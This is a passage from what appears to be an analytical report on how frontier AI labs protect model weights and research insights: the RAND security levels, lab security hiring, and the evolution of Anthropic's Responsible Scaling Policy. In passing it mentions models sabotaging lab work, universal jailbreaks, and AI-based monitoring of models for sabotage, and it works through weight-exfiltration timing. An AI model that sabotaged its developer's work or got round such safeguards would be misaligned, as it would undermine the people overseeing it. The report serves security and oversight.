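Incomplete protection can also be valuable. Nevo noted that most countries cannot exceed OC4, so a lab at SL4 would probably keep most governments out. The few states capable of more would have to use one of their scarce top-priority operations to break in. How much this helps depends on why theft is dangerous. If the main fear is that a terrorist group or a reckless small state will misuse a model, SL4 removes most of the danger. But if a single theft by any major power would be disastrous, as Yudkowsky believed, a lab that can stop all but the two or three strongest states is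 still not safe enough.

Nevo and colleagues also assumed that the thief would be a foreign state acting in secret. They warned that a lab would find it much harder to protect its weights in a country whose intelligence services use state power against domestic organizations.

### Extending the framework to research

In July 2026 RAND applied the same approach to algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five classes of attacker and defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. A lab at ISL3, for example, can likely stop criminal syndicates and insiders from stealing its insights. The levels build on those for weights, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them. But a lab might reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

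The list of attack methods grew by six, to 44. Five of the new methods rely on people being able to see, hear or repeat an idea. An attacker might draw it out of a researcher in conversation, learn it from a former employee, read it over someone's shoulder, or spy on an office from inside or outside. The sixth is to tamper with training data so that a model later reveals insights.

Many of the best protections for weights do not work for research insights. A lab can ban weights from laptops, but not the insights its researchers are developing. A limit on outgoing data that delays the theft of a 2-terabyte file by 23 days does not delay the theft of a one-page description of an insight.

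Researchers add to the problem because they value openness, speak at conferences, and work at home and in shared offices. An AI coding assistant with access to all of a lab's code might show one team's secret to another. Outsiders can infer some techniques from how a finished model behaves. The experts judged that even amateurs could use several methods, such as exploiting exposed passwords or badly configured systems, because these depend mainly on mistakes by the defender.

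Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly propose compartmentalization, dividing information so that each person can reach only part of it. If 300 researchers at a lab all know the same 12 valuable insights, a spy who recruits any one researcher can get all 12. If the lab divides the researchers and insights equally into six compartments, the same spy gets two insights, and only 50 people know each one. But a researcher who might have combined ideas from two compartments can no longer do so.

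The division becomes stricter at each level:

- **ISL1** adds only a few basic measures to those for weights and has no compartments.
- **ISL2** relies on an informal rule that teams share sensitive research only with people who need it.
- **ISL3** introduces formal compartments with lists of authorized people, codewords and separate confidentiality agreements. Staff can no longer use personal devices for AI research.
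- **ISL4** separates compartments with encryption and controls in the operating system. The lab restricts foreign travel, requires staff to report relationships, and may plant false information to trace leaks.
- **ISL5** forbids anyone to work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Staff cannot work remotely on the insights, and the measures include living quarters on site.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the first two levels impose little burden and that ISL3 resembles what security-conscious defense contractors already do. The highest two would change how a lab operates and might require government help. Securing research is likely to hurt productivity more than securing weights, because the restrictions apply to conversations, documents and travel rather than to a single file. A lab that adopted ISL5 might protect its existing ideas but have fewer new ones. The team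 takes no position on whether that would be worthwhile, or on which insights a lab should keep secret.

It rests on less evidence than the 2024 report. It drew on 20 experts, half of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Only one specialized in AI research, although researchers would bear most of the burden. The experts gave yes-or-no judgments about feasibility, which the team combined and converted to a five-point scale. A middling score could therefore mean that half the experts thought an attack was feasible and half did not, even if none of them thought the chance was about 50%.

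The experts' backgrounds also affected their answers. Most of those from intelligence considered soundproof rooms and shielding against electronic surveillance essential for stopping states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these measures were necessary or worth the money. The experts agreed much more about the danger from people, and consistently ranked spying through human contacts as the most serious threat.

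### Who helped define the problem

Of the 32 people interviewed for the 2024 report, 14 worked at frontier AI companies and another 4 had done so in the past, so more than half had experience inside the kind of company that the framework would be used to assess. They knew which measures a lab could adopt, but they may also have preferred measures that would not slow their employers down. The security staff among them had a different incentive, since a report calling for more security could strengthen their case for a larger budget. Nevo and colleagues did not break down opinions by employer, so readers cannot tell whether either interest affected the results.

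The experts who agreed to be named include the heads of security at two leading labs, Clinton at Anthropic and Vijay Bolina at Google DeepMind. Other named contributors are Phil Venables, Google Cloud's security chief; Anne Neuberger, then a senior White House cybersecurity official; and Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director. Nevo's team stressed that not every expert supported every conclusion. Lahav, the second author, came from the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* identifies him as the company's chief executive.

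Earlier advocates also contributed. The team thanks Heim, who had called for an extraordinary effort in 2022, and Holden Karnofsky, among others, for editing, reviewing or strategic advice. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, the funder that had looked for a security expert in 2018 without finding one.

The 2024 report credits its funding to "gifts from RAND supporters" without naming them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues funded the 2026 report with RAND's own income and philanthropic money, and they refer readers to a public list of donors. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings. The 20 experts consulted for the 2026 report are anonymous, but the team also asked for comments from people attending the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several leading labs founded.

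## How the labs built security teams

To carry out the measures RAND recommends, a lab needs staff to investigate employees who behave suspiciously, look for weaknesses in the hardware that runs the models, and search the offices for hidden microphones. OpenAI had not yet hired its first security specialist when Yudkowsky wrote his memo in 2017. By 2026 it had advertised a job for each of these tasks.

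### The first security heads

DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, had a security head years before OpenAI did. In July 2016 Ben Laurie, a veteran Google engineer and founding director of the Apache Software Foundation, became its head of security and transparency. DeepMind was then working with Britain's National Health Service, and privacy campaigners had attacked its access to a large set of patient records. Business Insider's *Google DeepMind has a new head of security* (2016) said Laurie's job was probably to help with these partnerships. An unnamed source in the AI industry guessed that DeepMind had hired him "for signaling rather than conviction". If the outlet was right, the appointment had little to do with preventing model theft.

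OpenAI hired Matt Knight in 2020, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI CISO Matt Knight steps down after over five years* (2026). He had co-founded Agitator, a small cybersecurity research company, and by 2024 he led security, IT and privacy at OpenAI, according to Black Hat's *Matthew Knight* (2024). His hiring fits his later statement that OpenAI began investing in security years before ChatGPT. At the time, OpenAI was about to let customers send requests to GPT-3 on its servers, so it would soon have a public service and other people's data to defend. That is a simpler explanation for the timing than the influence of the post by Zabel and Muehlhauser, which OpenAI staff had commented on a year before he was hired.

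Anthropic, founded in 2021, at first combined security with running its computers. Nova DasSarma, its lead systems architect, was responsible for both when she spoke to 80,000 Hours in March 2022. Ladish and a part-time colleague made up the whole security team that year, and DasSarma may have been that colleague. She had managed computers for university research groups and worked as a data engineer at technology companies. She had also co-founded a nonprofit that was building a computing cluster for academic AI safety researchers, partly with money from Open Philanthropy.

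She wanted to protect Anthropic's code and weights, and said that a file of a few gigabytes could cost millions of dollars to produce. Her suggestions were fairly simple. A lab could limit who had direct access to the weights and raise an alarm if someone tried to open files from Nebraska when every employee was in San Francisco. It could encrypt old versions of a model and move them to storage that takes hours to access. She also wanted to confine any code an AI model wrote so that the model could not run it with network access.

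DasSarma broadly agreed with her interviewer that nobody had a reliable way to stop a very well-funded attacker. She thought the most effective attack would always be social: an employee befriends someone at a party and later lets them into the building, where the visitor plugs a device into a computer. She still thought security work was worthwhile, because a lab that notices an attack in progress has a better chance of keeping its model contained for longer.

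### Clinton and the weights file

Jason Clinton became Anthropic's first chief information security officer (CISO) in April 2023, according to a speaker profile from the data company Databricks. He had started his book club for effective altruists the month before. His last job at Google was protecting the infrastructure behind the Chrome browser from advanced persistent threats, which are skilled attackers, often working for states, who try to stay hidden in a system for a long time.

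Late that year Clinton told VentureBeat that he spent almost half his time thinking about protecting one file, the weights of Anthropic's model Claude. The file got more of the company's security resources than anything else. He said that outsiders assumed Anthropic was guarding valuable intellectual property, but that the company worried much more about the technology reaching someone dangerous.

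A security chief has good reasons to say this to a reporter, but Clinton was one of only three senior leaders who reported directly to Anthropic's chief executive, which suggests the company took his work seriously. His small team handled everything from data security to physical security, and he had to do this without slowing down researchers who were eager to release new work.

Clinton also had trouble finding staff. "There are no AI security experts, because it just doesn't exist," he said. He looked instead for excellent security engineers who could learn quickly, because new chips and new computing clusters arrived every month. He was teaching these engineers about AI, whereas Zabel and Muehlhauser had hoped in 2019 to teach security to people who understood the risks of AI.

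### Executives and a general

From 2024 the labs brought in people who had already run security at large companies. Vijay Bolina led security at Google DeepMind when RAND consulted him for its 2024 report. John Flynn became DeepMind's vice president of security in May 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations*. Flynn had been a CISO at Amazon and Uber, directed information security at Facebook, and managed Google's security operations team before that.

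In October 2024 OpenAI hired Dane Stuckey to share the role of CISO with Knight, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Brings On Security Executive Dane Stuckey From Palantir* (2024) reported. Stuckey had spent more than ten years at the data analysis company Palantir, over six of them as its CISO. In a statement quoted in SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO*, he said the purpose of OpenAI's security was to protect hundreds of millions of users, help democratic institutions benefit from AI, and support the development of safe AGI. Knight also led work on Aardvark, an OpenAI project that uses AI to strengthen software defenses, before resigning in January 2026.

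Anthropic's next CISO was Vitaly Gudanets, and Clinton became his deputy. Gudanets had held the same job at Netflix for nearly four years and had worked at Google for more than a decade before that, according to Hill's *Anthropic Expands Security Team With CISO Hire From Netflix*. Security's reporting line may have changed too. Clinton had reported to the chief executive in 2023, but when Anthropic appointed Rahul Patil as chief technology officer, it put him in charge of an engineering organization that included security. Large companies often add such layers as they grow, so this doesn't show that security mattered less.

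OpenAI also added Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led both the NSA and US Cyber Command, to its board. In its announcement of June 13, 2024, OpenAI (2024) said its security had to protect the supercomputers on which it trains models, its "sensitive model weights" and its customers' data. It also hoped Nakasone would help it learn how AI could detect attacks on hospitals, schools and banks.

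Few people know more than Nakasone about how a leading intelligence service operates, but he was a board member and did not run OpenAI's defenses. He joined the Safety and Security Committee, which advises the full board. OpenAI had formed the committee that May and named Knight to it as one of the company's own experts. Nakasone could press the company's leaders to spend more on security, but nothing public shows what he asked for or whether they agreed.

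### Investigators and room sweepers

Job advertisements show what kinds of work the labs wanted done, though not whether they filled the jobs. OpenAI's are the most varied.

The clearest link between an outside promise and a security job is in OpenAI's August 2024 advertisement for a *Technical Insider Risk Investigator*. OpenAI wrote that it was hiring "as a part of our commitment to the White House", a little over a year after it had promised to protect unreleased weights. The investigator would combine data from different systems to spot unusual employee behavior, look into suspicious cases with the legal and human resources departments, and oversee controls that stop data from leaving. In an advertisement live in 2026, OpenAI also sought a *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* to build automatic detection of insider threats and balance preventive controls against the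 inconvenience they cause, a tradeoff that had divided RAND's experts.

By October 2025 OpenAI was looking for someone to build and lead a program of technical surveillance countermeasures, the search for hidden microphones, cameras and similar devices. OpenAI's job listing *Corporate Security Senior Manager* placed the role in a group that also protected prominent employees' homes, company events and travel. The program's team found a recording device while sweeping a conference room on September 30, 2026, as Forlini (2026) reported in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*.

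Some job advertisements seem to be written with state attackers in mind. OpenAI required candidates for *Senior Global Security Investigator* to have deep knowledge of geopolitical threats and to hold a US security clearance or be able to get one. Its advertisement for a *Security Researcher, Trusted Computing and Cryptography* describes looking for weaknesses that cut across several layers of a computer system. RAND's higher security levels depend on special hardware and on protecting data while a chip processes it, so a lab needs people who can tell whether those protections work.

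OpenAI would need some of its other security jobs even if its models could never hurt anyone. Its *Personnel Security Specialist* would help employees get clearances so that the company could do classified work for government customers. Judging by its title, the *Secure Manufacturing and Stealth Investigator* job seems meant to help keep unreleased products secret. People in these jobs might also stop a foreign spy.

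The other labs' job advertisements were less unusual. Around the time Gudanets arrived, The Stack reported that Anthropic was hiring widely, with openings in incident response, cloud security and the isolation of software running on shared machines. Google DeepMind's advertisement for a *Strategy & Operations Lead, Global Security* described a team that handled physical and information security together and worked with Google's teams.

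### Headcounts, pay and budgets

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not publish the size of their security teams or what they spend on them. A headcount for DeepMind would also be hard to interpret, because it would leave out people at Google who protect the systems the two share.

Anthropic has come closest to giving a number for its security staff. The company wrote in its frontier safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, that it expected the security part of ASL-3 to require "roughly 5-10% of employees" in security and "security-adjacent" work. It first applied ASL-3 to a model in May 2025. By that November it had more than 2,000 employees, up from about 300 in December 2023, according to Pasricha (2025). If Anthropic met its own expectation, it had roughly 100 to 200 people in such work. The company did not define "security-adjacent", so the total might include engineers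 who spend most of their time on something else.

The share may already have been 10 percent in February 2024, if the "few dozen" security staff Ladish mentioned that month meant 30 out of about 300 employees.

Salaries are easier to find than budgets. OpenAI offered the insider-threat engineer $266,000 to $385,000 a year plus equity. Anthropic lists $320,000 to $405,000 for a *Senior Software Security Engineer*. At the middle of Anthropic's range, salaries would total about $36 million a year for a team of 100 and $73 million for a team of 200. Junior staff would lower these figures, but equity, equipment and outside testers would add to them, so they give only a rough idea of the scale.

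### Did the 2019 forecast come true?

Zabel and Muehlhauser had thought demand would probably pass 25 security experts within ten years, and plausibly 75. If every security employee at a frontier lab counts toward that demand, it passed both numbers early. Anthropic alone probably had more than 25 by February 2024, and would have had at least 100 in late 2025 if it met its own expectation.

But the forecast was about jobs focused on catastrophic risks, and most lab security jobs are hard to classify that way because the same work also protects against ordinary risks. The Anthropic engineer in the advertisement would build systems that check who is logging in and that store passwords and keys. Those systems protect the weights, customers' conversations and the payroll. Clinton's responsibilities at Anthropic included compliance and IT, and Knight's at OpenAI included privacy.

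One way around this is to count working time instead of people. Suppose Anthropic has 100 security staff who spend a quarter of their time protecting weights and research from theft. That equals 25 full-time jobs, which only just reaches the lower forecast. If it has 200 staff who spend half their time this way, close to the share Clinton gave for himself, that equals 100 full-time jobs and easily exceeds the higher forecast. Both shares are guesses. The calculation also covers only one lab, so adding OpenAI and Google DeepMind would raise the totals.

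Chaver's count, the best available for a narrow definition, is equivalent to 40 to 60 people working full time, which is between 25 and 75. Chaver counted work that people did, whereas Zabel and Muehlhauser predicted demand, which also includes jobs that employers could not fill. Clinton's complaint about the shortage of engineers suggests that some jobs did go unfilled.

The prediction of more than 25 therefore looks correct under almost any reasonable definition, several years before its 2029 deadline. The prediction of more than 75 was correct if ordinary lab security staff count, and remains uncertain if they don't.

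### Where the recruits came from

At least four of the security leaders named here had worked at Google: Laurie, Clinton, Flynn and Gudanets. Stuckey came from Palantir and Knight from a company he had co-founded. DasSarma is the only one who clearly had ties to the community worried about AI catastrophe before taking charge of a lab's security. She said a piece of fiction about an AI that rapidly grows more powerful was one of the things that made her think safety might be important. Clinton is harder to classify because he had helped effective altruists enter the field but had learned his trade at Google.

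The job advertisements suggest that the labs also wanted experienced people below the leadership, though the leaders may not be typical of their teams. OpenAI asked for at least three years of relevant work for its insider-risk investigator and at least five for its insider-threat engineer. The jobs that involve clearances would suit people who had worked in government or for defense contractors, although OpenAI did not always require applicants to hold a clearance already. Someone who had just retrained after reading career advice would have struggled to get any of these jobs.

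Security professionals could still find their way to the labs through career-advice organizations. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, DasSarma told them that Anthropic "almost certainly has a role for you". Anthropic's advertisement for a software security engineer appeared on an effective altruism job board that takes most of its listings from 80,000 Hours and a similar organization, Probably Good. None of the labs has said how many people it hired this way. The route seems to have mattered most in 2022, when Anthropic's security team was tiny.

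People can also care about preventing catastrophe without a background in effective altruism. Flynn told SecurityWeek that he considered AI the most important technology in a long time and "just had to drop everything" to help make it safe. He had taught himself about AI, much of it in his spare time. In 2019 Zabel and Muehlhauser worried that senior professionals would not leave prestigious jobs for this kind of work. By 2024 the frontier labs were prestigious employers themselves, largely because of their commercial success.

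Commercial growth probably explains most of the increase in security staff. Between December 2023 and November 2025, Anthropic's workforce grew nearly sevenfold. If security staff stayed at 10 percent of employees, their number would have risen from about 30 to more than 200 without the company giving security higher priority. Growth also created new kinds of security work, such as protecting customers' data and meeting government contract requirements.

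Commercial interest explains less about what the staff were meant to protect. A company worried only about revenue might not have had its security chief spend half his time on model weights in 2023, or set a minimum staffing level in a policy on catastrophic risks. OpenAI linked its insider-risk investigator to a political promise rather than a product.

Commercial and public motives can also lead to the same measures. OpenAI had been strengthening its security since 2024, but it moved faster after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarized in OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. OpenAI believed DeepSeek had used distillation, which requires only the answers that any customer can get. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports that OpenAI kept internal systems offline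 unless someone approved a connection, added biometric access controls, and let employees discuss a sensitive project only with colleagues cleared for it. These measures would do little to stop distillation, but they would make spying harder.

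## Security commitments in the labs' safety policies

A lab can employ 100 security engineers without disclosing which attackers they are trying to stop. Starting in 2023, the leading labs published frontier safety policies, which tie a lab's protections to how dangerous its models could be. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was the first, and it is the most useful to follow because Anthropic has revised it repeatedly and explained many of the changes.

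### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023, two months after promising the White House that it would protect unreleased model weights. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 was for models that could make catastrophic misuse substantially more likely. To meet ASL-3, Anthropic had to make theft unlikely for attackers without state backing and expensive even for states. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

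In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced much of the detail about particular measures with a requirement that the company be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic wrote in the change log that this would let it adapt as it learned more about the risks. A security team may reasonably want the freedom to replace measures that no longer work. But it is much harder for an outside auditor to check whether a company is "highly protected" than whether it uses security keys.

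Anthropic restored some of the detail in a nonbinding list of planned measures. It intended to end its staff's standing access to the weights, plant fake weights as bait for intruders, and regularly sweep its premises for listening devices. In version 2.0, Anthropic also dropped a promise to protect ASL-2 models against distillation, on the grounds that those models were not yet dangerous enough to need it.

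### Which attackers ASL-3 covers

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it was worried about models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it adopted the stronger protections as a precaution because it could no longer rule out the need for them. Half of ASL-3 deals with misuse by customers, and the other half with the theft of weights, for which it divides attackers into two groups.

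| ASL-3 aims to stop | ASL-3 does not cover |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organized cybercrime groups and terrorist organizations | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from unknown software flaws |
| Corporate espionage teams | |
| State programs that use broad, untargeted techniques | State programs that single out Anthropic, for example with new attack methods or a recruited insider |
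| "Basic" insiders, who cannot get access to systems that process the weights | "Sophisticated" insiders, who have lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access, and insiders working for a state |

The word "sophisticated" is misleading because Anthropic defines it by access, not skill. Even a careless engineer counts as a sophisticated insider if they can request time on the servers that run Claude, while a brilliant hacker in the finance department counts as a basic one. ASL-3 therefore does not commit Anthropic to stopping the employees best placed to copy the weights, although some of its measures make theft harder for them too. This puts ASL-3 below RAND's SL3, which requires a lab to stop insiders as well as criminal gangs.

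Anthropic broadened this exclusion on May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4. Its policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 of the policy excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Some critics suspected that Anthropic had relaxed the rule because it was about to fail to meet it. The timing is consistent with that suspicion but does not prove it.

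Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. For weapons, it thought the main danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It expected this to happen more likely through a universal jailbreak, which is a way of phrasing requests that reliably gets around a model's safeguards, than through theft. It also reasoned that few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk. For models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher, Anthropic was mainly worried that the model itself might sabotage the company's work, which could happen without anyone stealing the model.

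The first reason is weaker than it looks, because one thief can supply a large number of users. LLaMA spread across the internet within days of a single leak. The risk added by a small group of insiders depends on how trustworthy they are. Sella Nevo calculated that with 50 employees, each 98 percent likely to be honest, a leak is more likely than not. If each is 99.9 percent likely to be honest, the chance falls to about 5 percent. Anthropic may believe its staff are closer to the higher figure, but it published no estimate.

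The second reason omits Aschenbrenner's warning that rival governments could steal a model that can do AI research. Critics argued that such a model needed much stronger security rather than an exception.

### What Anthropic installed

Anthropic added more than 100 security measures for ASL-3. The most important against insider threats is two-party control. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. A hacker who takes over one employee's account still needs a second person to approve the request. Two employees working together could defeat the system, and so could one employee whose colleagues approve requests without reading them.

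Company laptops run only approved software, which blocks simpler malware. Programmers must sign their changes to sensitive code, and some changes need extra reviewers. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, to avoid slowing everyone down.

In May 2025, 5.2 percent of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles, just above the minimum the company had expected to need. Anthropic had also passed several standard industry audits. These are useful evidence that a company follows orderly procedures, but customers ask many ordinary software companies for the same certificates, which do not show that a company could keep out a criminal syndicate. An earlier outside review of Anthropic's ASL-3 design had suggested important improvements. Anthropic listed reducing the number of "exceptions and bypasses" to its own controls among the work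 still to do.

### Limits on outbound data

Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights, which security specialists call an egress bandwidth control. It described this measure as more unusual and experimental than its others. If the weights fill 2 terabytes, a thief would need about 5.6 hours to copy them out at 100 megabytes a second, but about 23 days at 1 megabyte a second.

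The first thief could finish overnight, while the staff are away, but the second would have to stay hidden for more than three weeks while sending out data around the clock, which gives defenders many chances to notice and cut the connection. The limit also works against a thief who has already got past the other defenses. The lab could still serve customers, because text is tiny compared with weights. At roughly four bytes per token, 1 megabyte a second is enough for about 250,000 tokens a second.

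Anthropic found that setting limits on outbound data also made suspicious traffic easier to spot, because its engineers had to work out where data was leaving the company's systems and why. It called the limits preliminary and expected to lower them over time until a thief would find it very difficult to finish before anyone noticed. It did not publish the limits, so outsiders cannot tell whether a theft would take hours or weeks.

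A thief could shorten the transfer by shrinking the file. Engineers often compress a model by storing each weight less precisely, as someone had done with the leaked Mistral model. A version a quarter of the size might work nearly as well and would take under six days to copy at 1 megabyte a second. A thief could also use several routes at once, so the limit has to apply to all of them combined.

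Limiting how fast data can leave a lab's network helps only if the lab is also monitoring for theft. The SolarWinds attackers went unnoticed for 14 months. In that time, a thief could copy 2 terabytes at only 54 kilobytes a second, slow enough to hide in ordinary traffic unless the lab examined what was leaving as well as how fast. The limits also don't stop an employee from carrying out a storage drive, an intruder from altering the model in place, or anyone from stealing a short document.

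### Was Anthropic keeping its commitments?

Anthropic does not run Claude only in its own buildings. It also sells access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose data centers hold copies of the weights. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that this arrangement probably broke Anthropic's policy. His post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), makes the case in four steps:

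1. ASL-3 promises strong protection against corporate espionage teams, and does not exempt those of Anthropic's cloud providers.
2. Copies of the weights sit in many of those providers' ordinary data centers.
3. A senior executive at one of the providers could give such a team almost unlimited physical access to the machines, for example by having someone alter the access logs.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights from a running machine without much difficulty.

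For the fourth step, Habryka relied partly on an Anthropic paper about protecting models during use. Most of the measures it recommends were not yet standard in data centers, so he inferred that Anthropic's providers had not fully implemented them.

Jason Clinton, by then Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied that the company applied ASL-3 to all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss particular partners. According to Habryka, Clinton later added by email that the May 2025 change to the policy dealt with the concern. Holden Karnofsky, the Open Philanthropy co-founder, who had joined Anthropic, also said the scenario was outside the policy's scope, reading "insider" to include people at partner companies with authorized access.

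Most of the argument that followed was about the word "insiders". Habryka said that everyone he had asked took it to mean people who worked at Anthropic. He estimated that the broader reading might exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the company's promise, when readers would have expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorized access to the weights. Habryka pointed out that the policy refers to access to "systems that process model weights", which is a much larger category than permission to see the weights. A technician who can open the server cabinet, for example, has access to the system but no permission to see the weights.

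Karnofsky acknowledged that he had been thinking of authorized access and did not know why the policy was worded differently. His reading narrowed the exemption, so the promise again included protection against most of the providers' staff. He still had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against them, but said he was not up to date on all the details and that the judgment was not his to make.

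Another commenter argued that Amazon's servers are designed so that no employee, however senior, can read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had examined the design and found no gaps. Habryka replied that people with unlimited physical access to a machine have a long record of breaking into it. Both could be right, since a system can be very hard to enter through its software and still be vulnerable to someone who has tools and time alone with the hardware.

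Habryka thought a theft like this was unlikely. He estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worthwhile within the next year, and compared the resulting scandal to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Karnofsky doubted that such teams existed. He was mainly concerned at that stage about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and a Google executive stealing Claude would not help them much. This is a good reason for a company to leave the threat out of its policy, but it doesn't show that the policy left it out.

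The dispute showed that a careful reader and a senior employee could disagree about whether the most detailed security promise any lab had made covered thousands of people, but it did not establish a violation. Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the following February, repeated the definition based on access to systems and did not say whether cloud providers' staff were insiders.

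### Version 3.0

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic (2026) released a complete rewrite of the policy. The old version required Anthropic to keep the risk from its models acceptably low whatever other companies did, and to stop if it could not. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for existing models. Its recommendations for the industry are stricter, but it wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, enough to stop most standard operations by leading intelligence services, for models that could automate the work of large research teams and for models that could help expert teams create new biological or chemical weapons with the potential to cause a worse catastrophe than any past one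 of that kind. For models that could automate research, it also recommends protection against insiders with the highest levels of access, including the chief executive.

Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses to improve its security and the others continue, the least careful developers determine how fast the field moves, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

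A hypothetical example shows how the argument applies to theft. Three labs have equally capable models, and each has a 30 percent chance of losing its weights this year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that thieves get at least one model is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. If one lab spends heavily on security and cuts its risk to 5 percent, the overall chance falls only to 53 percent, because thieves can still steal from the other two. If all three cut their risk to 5 percent, the overall chance falls to 14 percent.

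The argument is much weaker when one lab is well ahead, because its weights are the only ones worth a major operation to steal and its security matters more than anyone else's. Anthropic allowed for this by promising to delay development if it has a model capable of greatly speeding up AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would delay as needed until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promised to delay if every competitor with such a model has strong protections and Anthropic's are worse. Both promises depend on Anthropic's judgment of what its competitors have, and it warned that it would often lack the information to be sure.

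RAND's work supports the claim that there are limits to what a company can do alone, since Nevo and colleagues thought a lab would need government help to reach SL5 in full. However, Anthropic mostly recommends SL4, which RAND expected to be expensive and inconvenient, a different problem from needing government help. The limits RAND found therefore explain why Anthropic would not promise to stop the strongest states, but competition must explain most of its reluctance to promise SL4.

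Critics of the old policy wanted different things. Habryka had long considered its security commitments unrealistically aggressive, and a company that makes a promise it cannot keep must eventually break or redefine it. Karnofsky had also come to think, during their argument, that the policory was too detailed, because nobody could know years ahead which measures would matter most. On this view, version 3.0 was more honest. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), welcomed its attention to insiders and its mention of SL4, although these are recommendations for the industry, not promises by Anthropic.

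The drawback is that outsiders have less to hold Anthropic to. The old policy was supposed to stop the company from going ahead with a more dangerous model if its security was too weak. Now Anthropic sets public goals in a document called the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it says are not "hard commitments", and grades its own progress. It hopes that publishing the goals will push its departments to cooperate on work that conflicts with immediate commercial priorities, as it believes the ASL-3 deadline did. That is plausible, but missing the ASL-3 deadline could also have led to a pause. The security terms had changed little by version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026.

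### The roadmap in October 2026

In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic wrote that stopping states and sophisticated insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Six months later, according to a security blogger's reading, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it said that no frontier developer could stop nation-state attackers. It also expected the problem to get harder, because new data centers give attackers more places to try, not all equally well protected, and because better AI models help attackers faster than defenders can adapt. And as Anthropic makes it harder to misuse or distill its models through ordinary accounts, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

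Anthropic's main security goal in the roadmap, which it updated on October 19, 2026, is to harden its internal systems generally by July 1, 2027. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of important improvements. In October it added the physical security of data centers and the security of the underlying computing platform, because it was building more of its own data centers and running more machines directly. It also wants to have central records of all its critical AI development work by January 1, 2027, and to use AI systems to search them for signs of spying or sabotage by people or models.

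Anthropic considers it plausible that AI systems could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the hardening is not due until the middle of that year. The security program does not promise SL4, and if Anthropic's fastest forecast is right, it could have a model for which it recommends SL4 before the program is finished.

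Two more ambitious projects have had mixed results. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of the roadmap, lists the candidates the company considered in February 2026. They included continuously vetting staff in high-risk jobs, letting researchers use models only through a controlled interface, and identifying the company's most valuable algorithmic insights to protect them better. In April, Anthropic chose two others.

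One was a small prototype of what Anthropic's work would look like under extreme security, with isolated networks, a few tightly limited remote connections and matching physical protection. The prototype would also show how much productivity the company would lose by working this way. The first phase was due on May 15. On May 5, Anthropic moved the date to September 30 so that staff could work on general hardening first. It also wrote that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one or two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

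By October it had built prototype environments and run real workloads in them to measure the lost productivity. It had also listed the controls it would need and begun to put them into use. But it had not focused on the physical security in the original plan, "in favor of other work", and an isolated network offers less protection if an intruder can physically reach it. The lab judged that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal, which is generous because the prototype lacked one of its main parts.

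Anthropic also said in October that it would soon deploy systems for running models in isolated environments. This can be consistent with its doubts in May, because software that runs a finished model has a narrow function and needs few connections, while researchers constantly move code, data and results between machines. Anthropic may therefore be able to isolate the models it serves to customers long before it can isolate its researchers' work.

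The second project concerns tampering. Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from a particular set of weights, so the check should fail if an intruder secretly replaced or altered the model. As part of this work, Anthropic began to attach a signature, a code that reveals any later change, to all model output that moves between its internal systems. Anthropic has found one problem through the signatures so far, a very rare and harmless glitch. The project is one of the few at labs aimed at the integrity problem that Banerjee and Aarne thought the field had neglected. It does not protect against theft, because stolen weights work just as well without a signature.

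### The other labs

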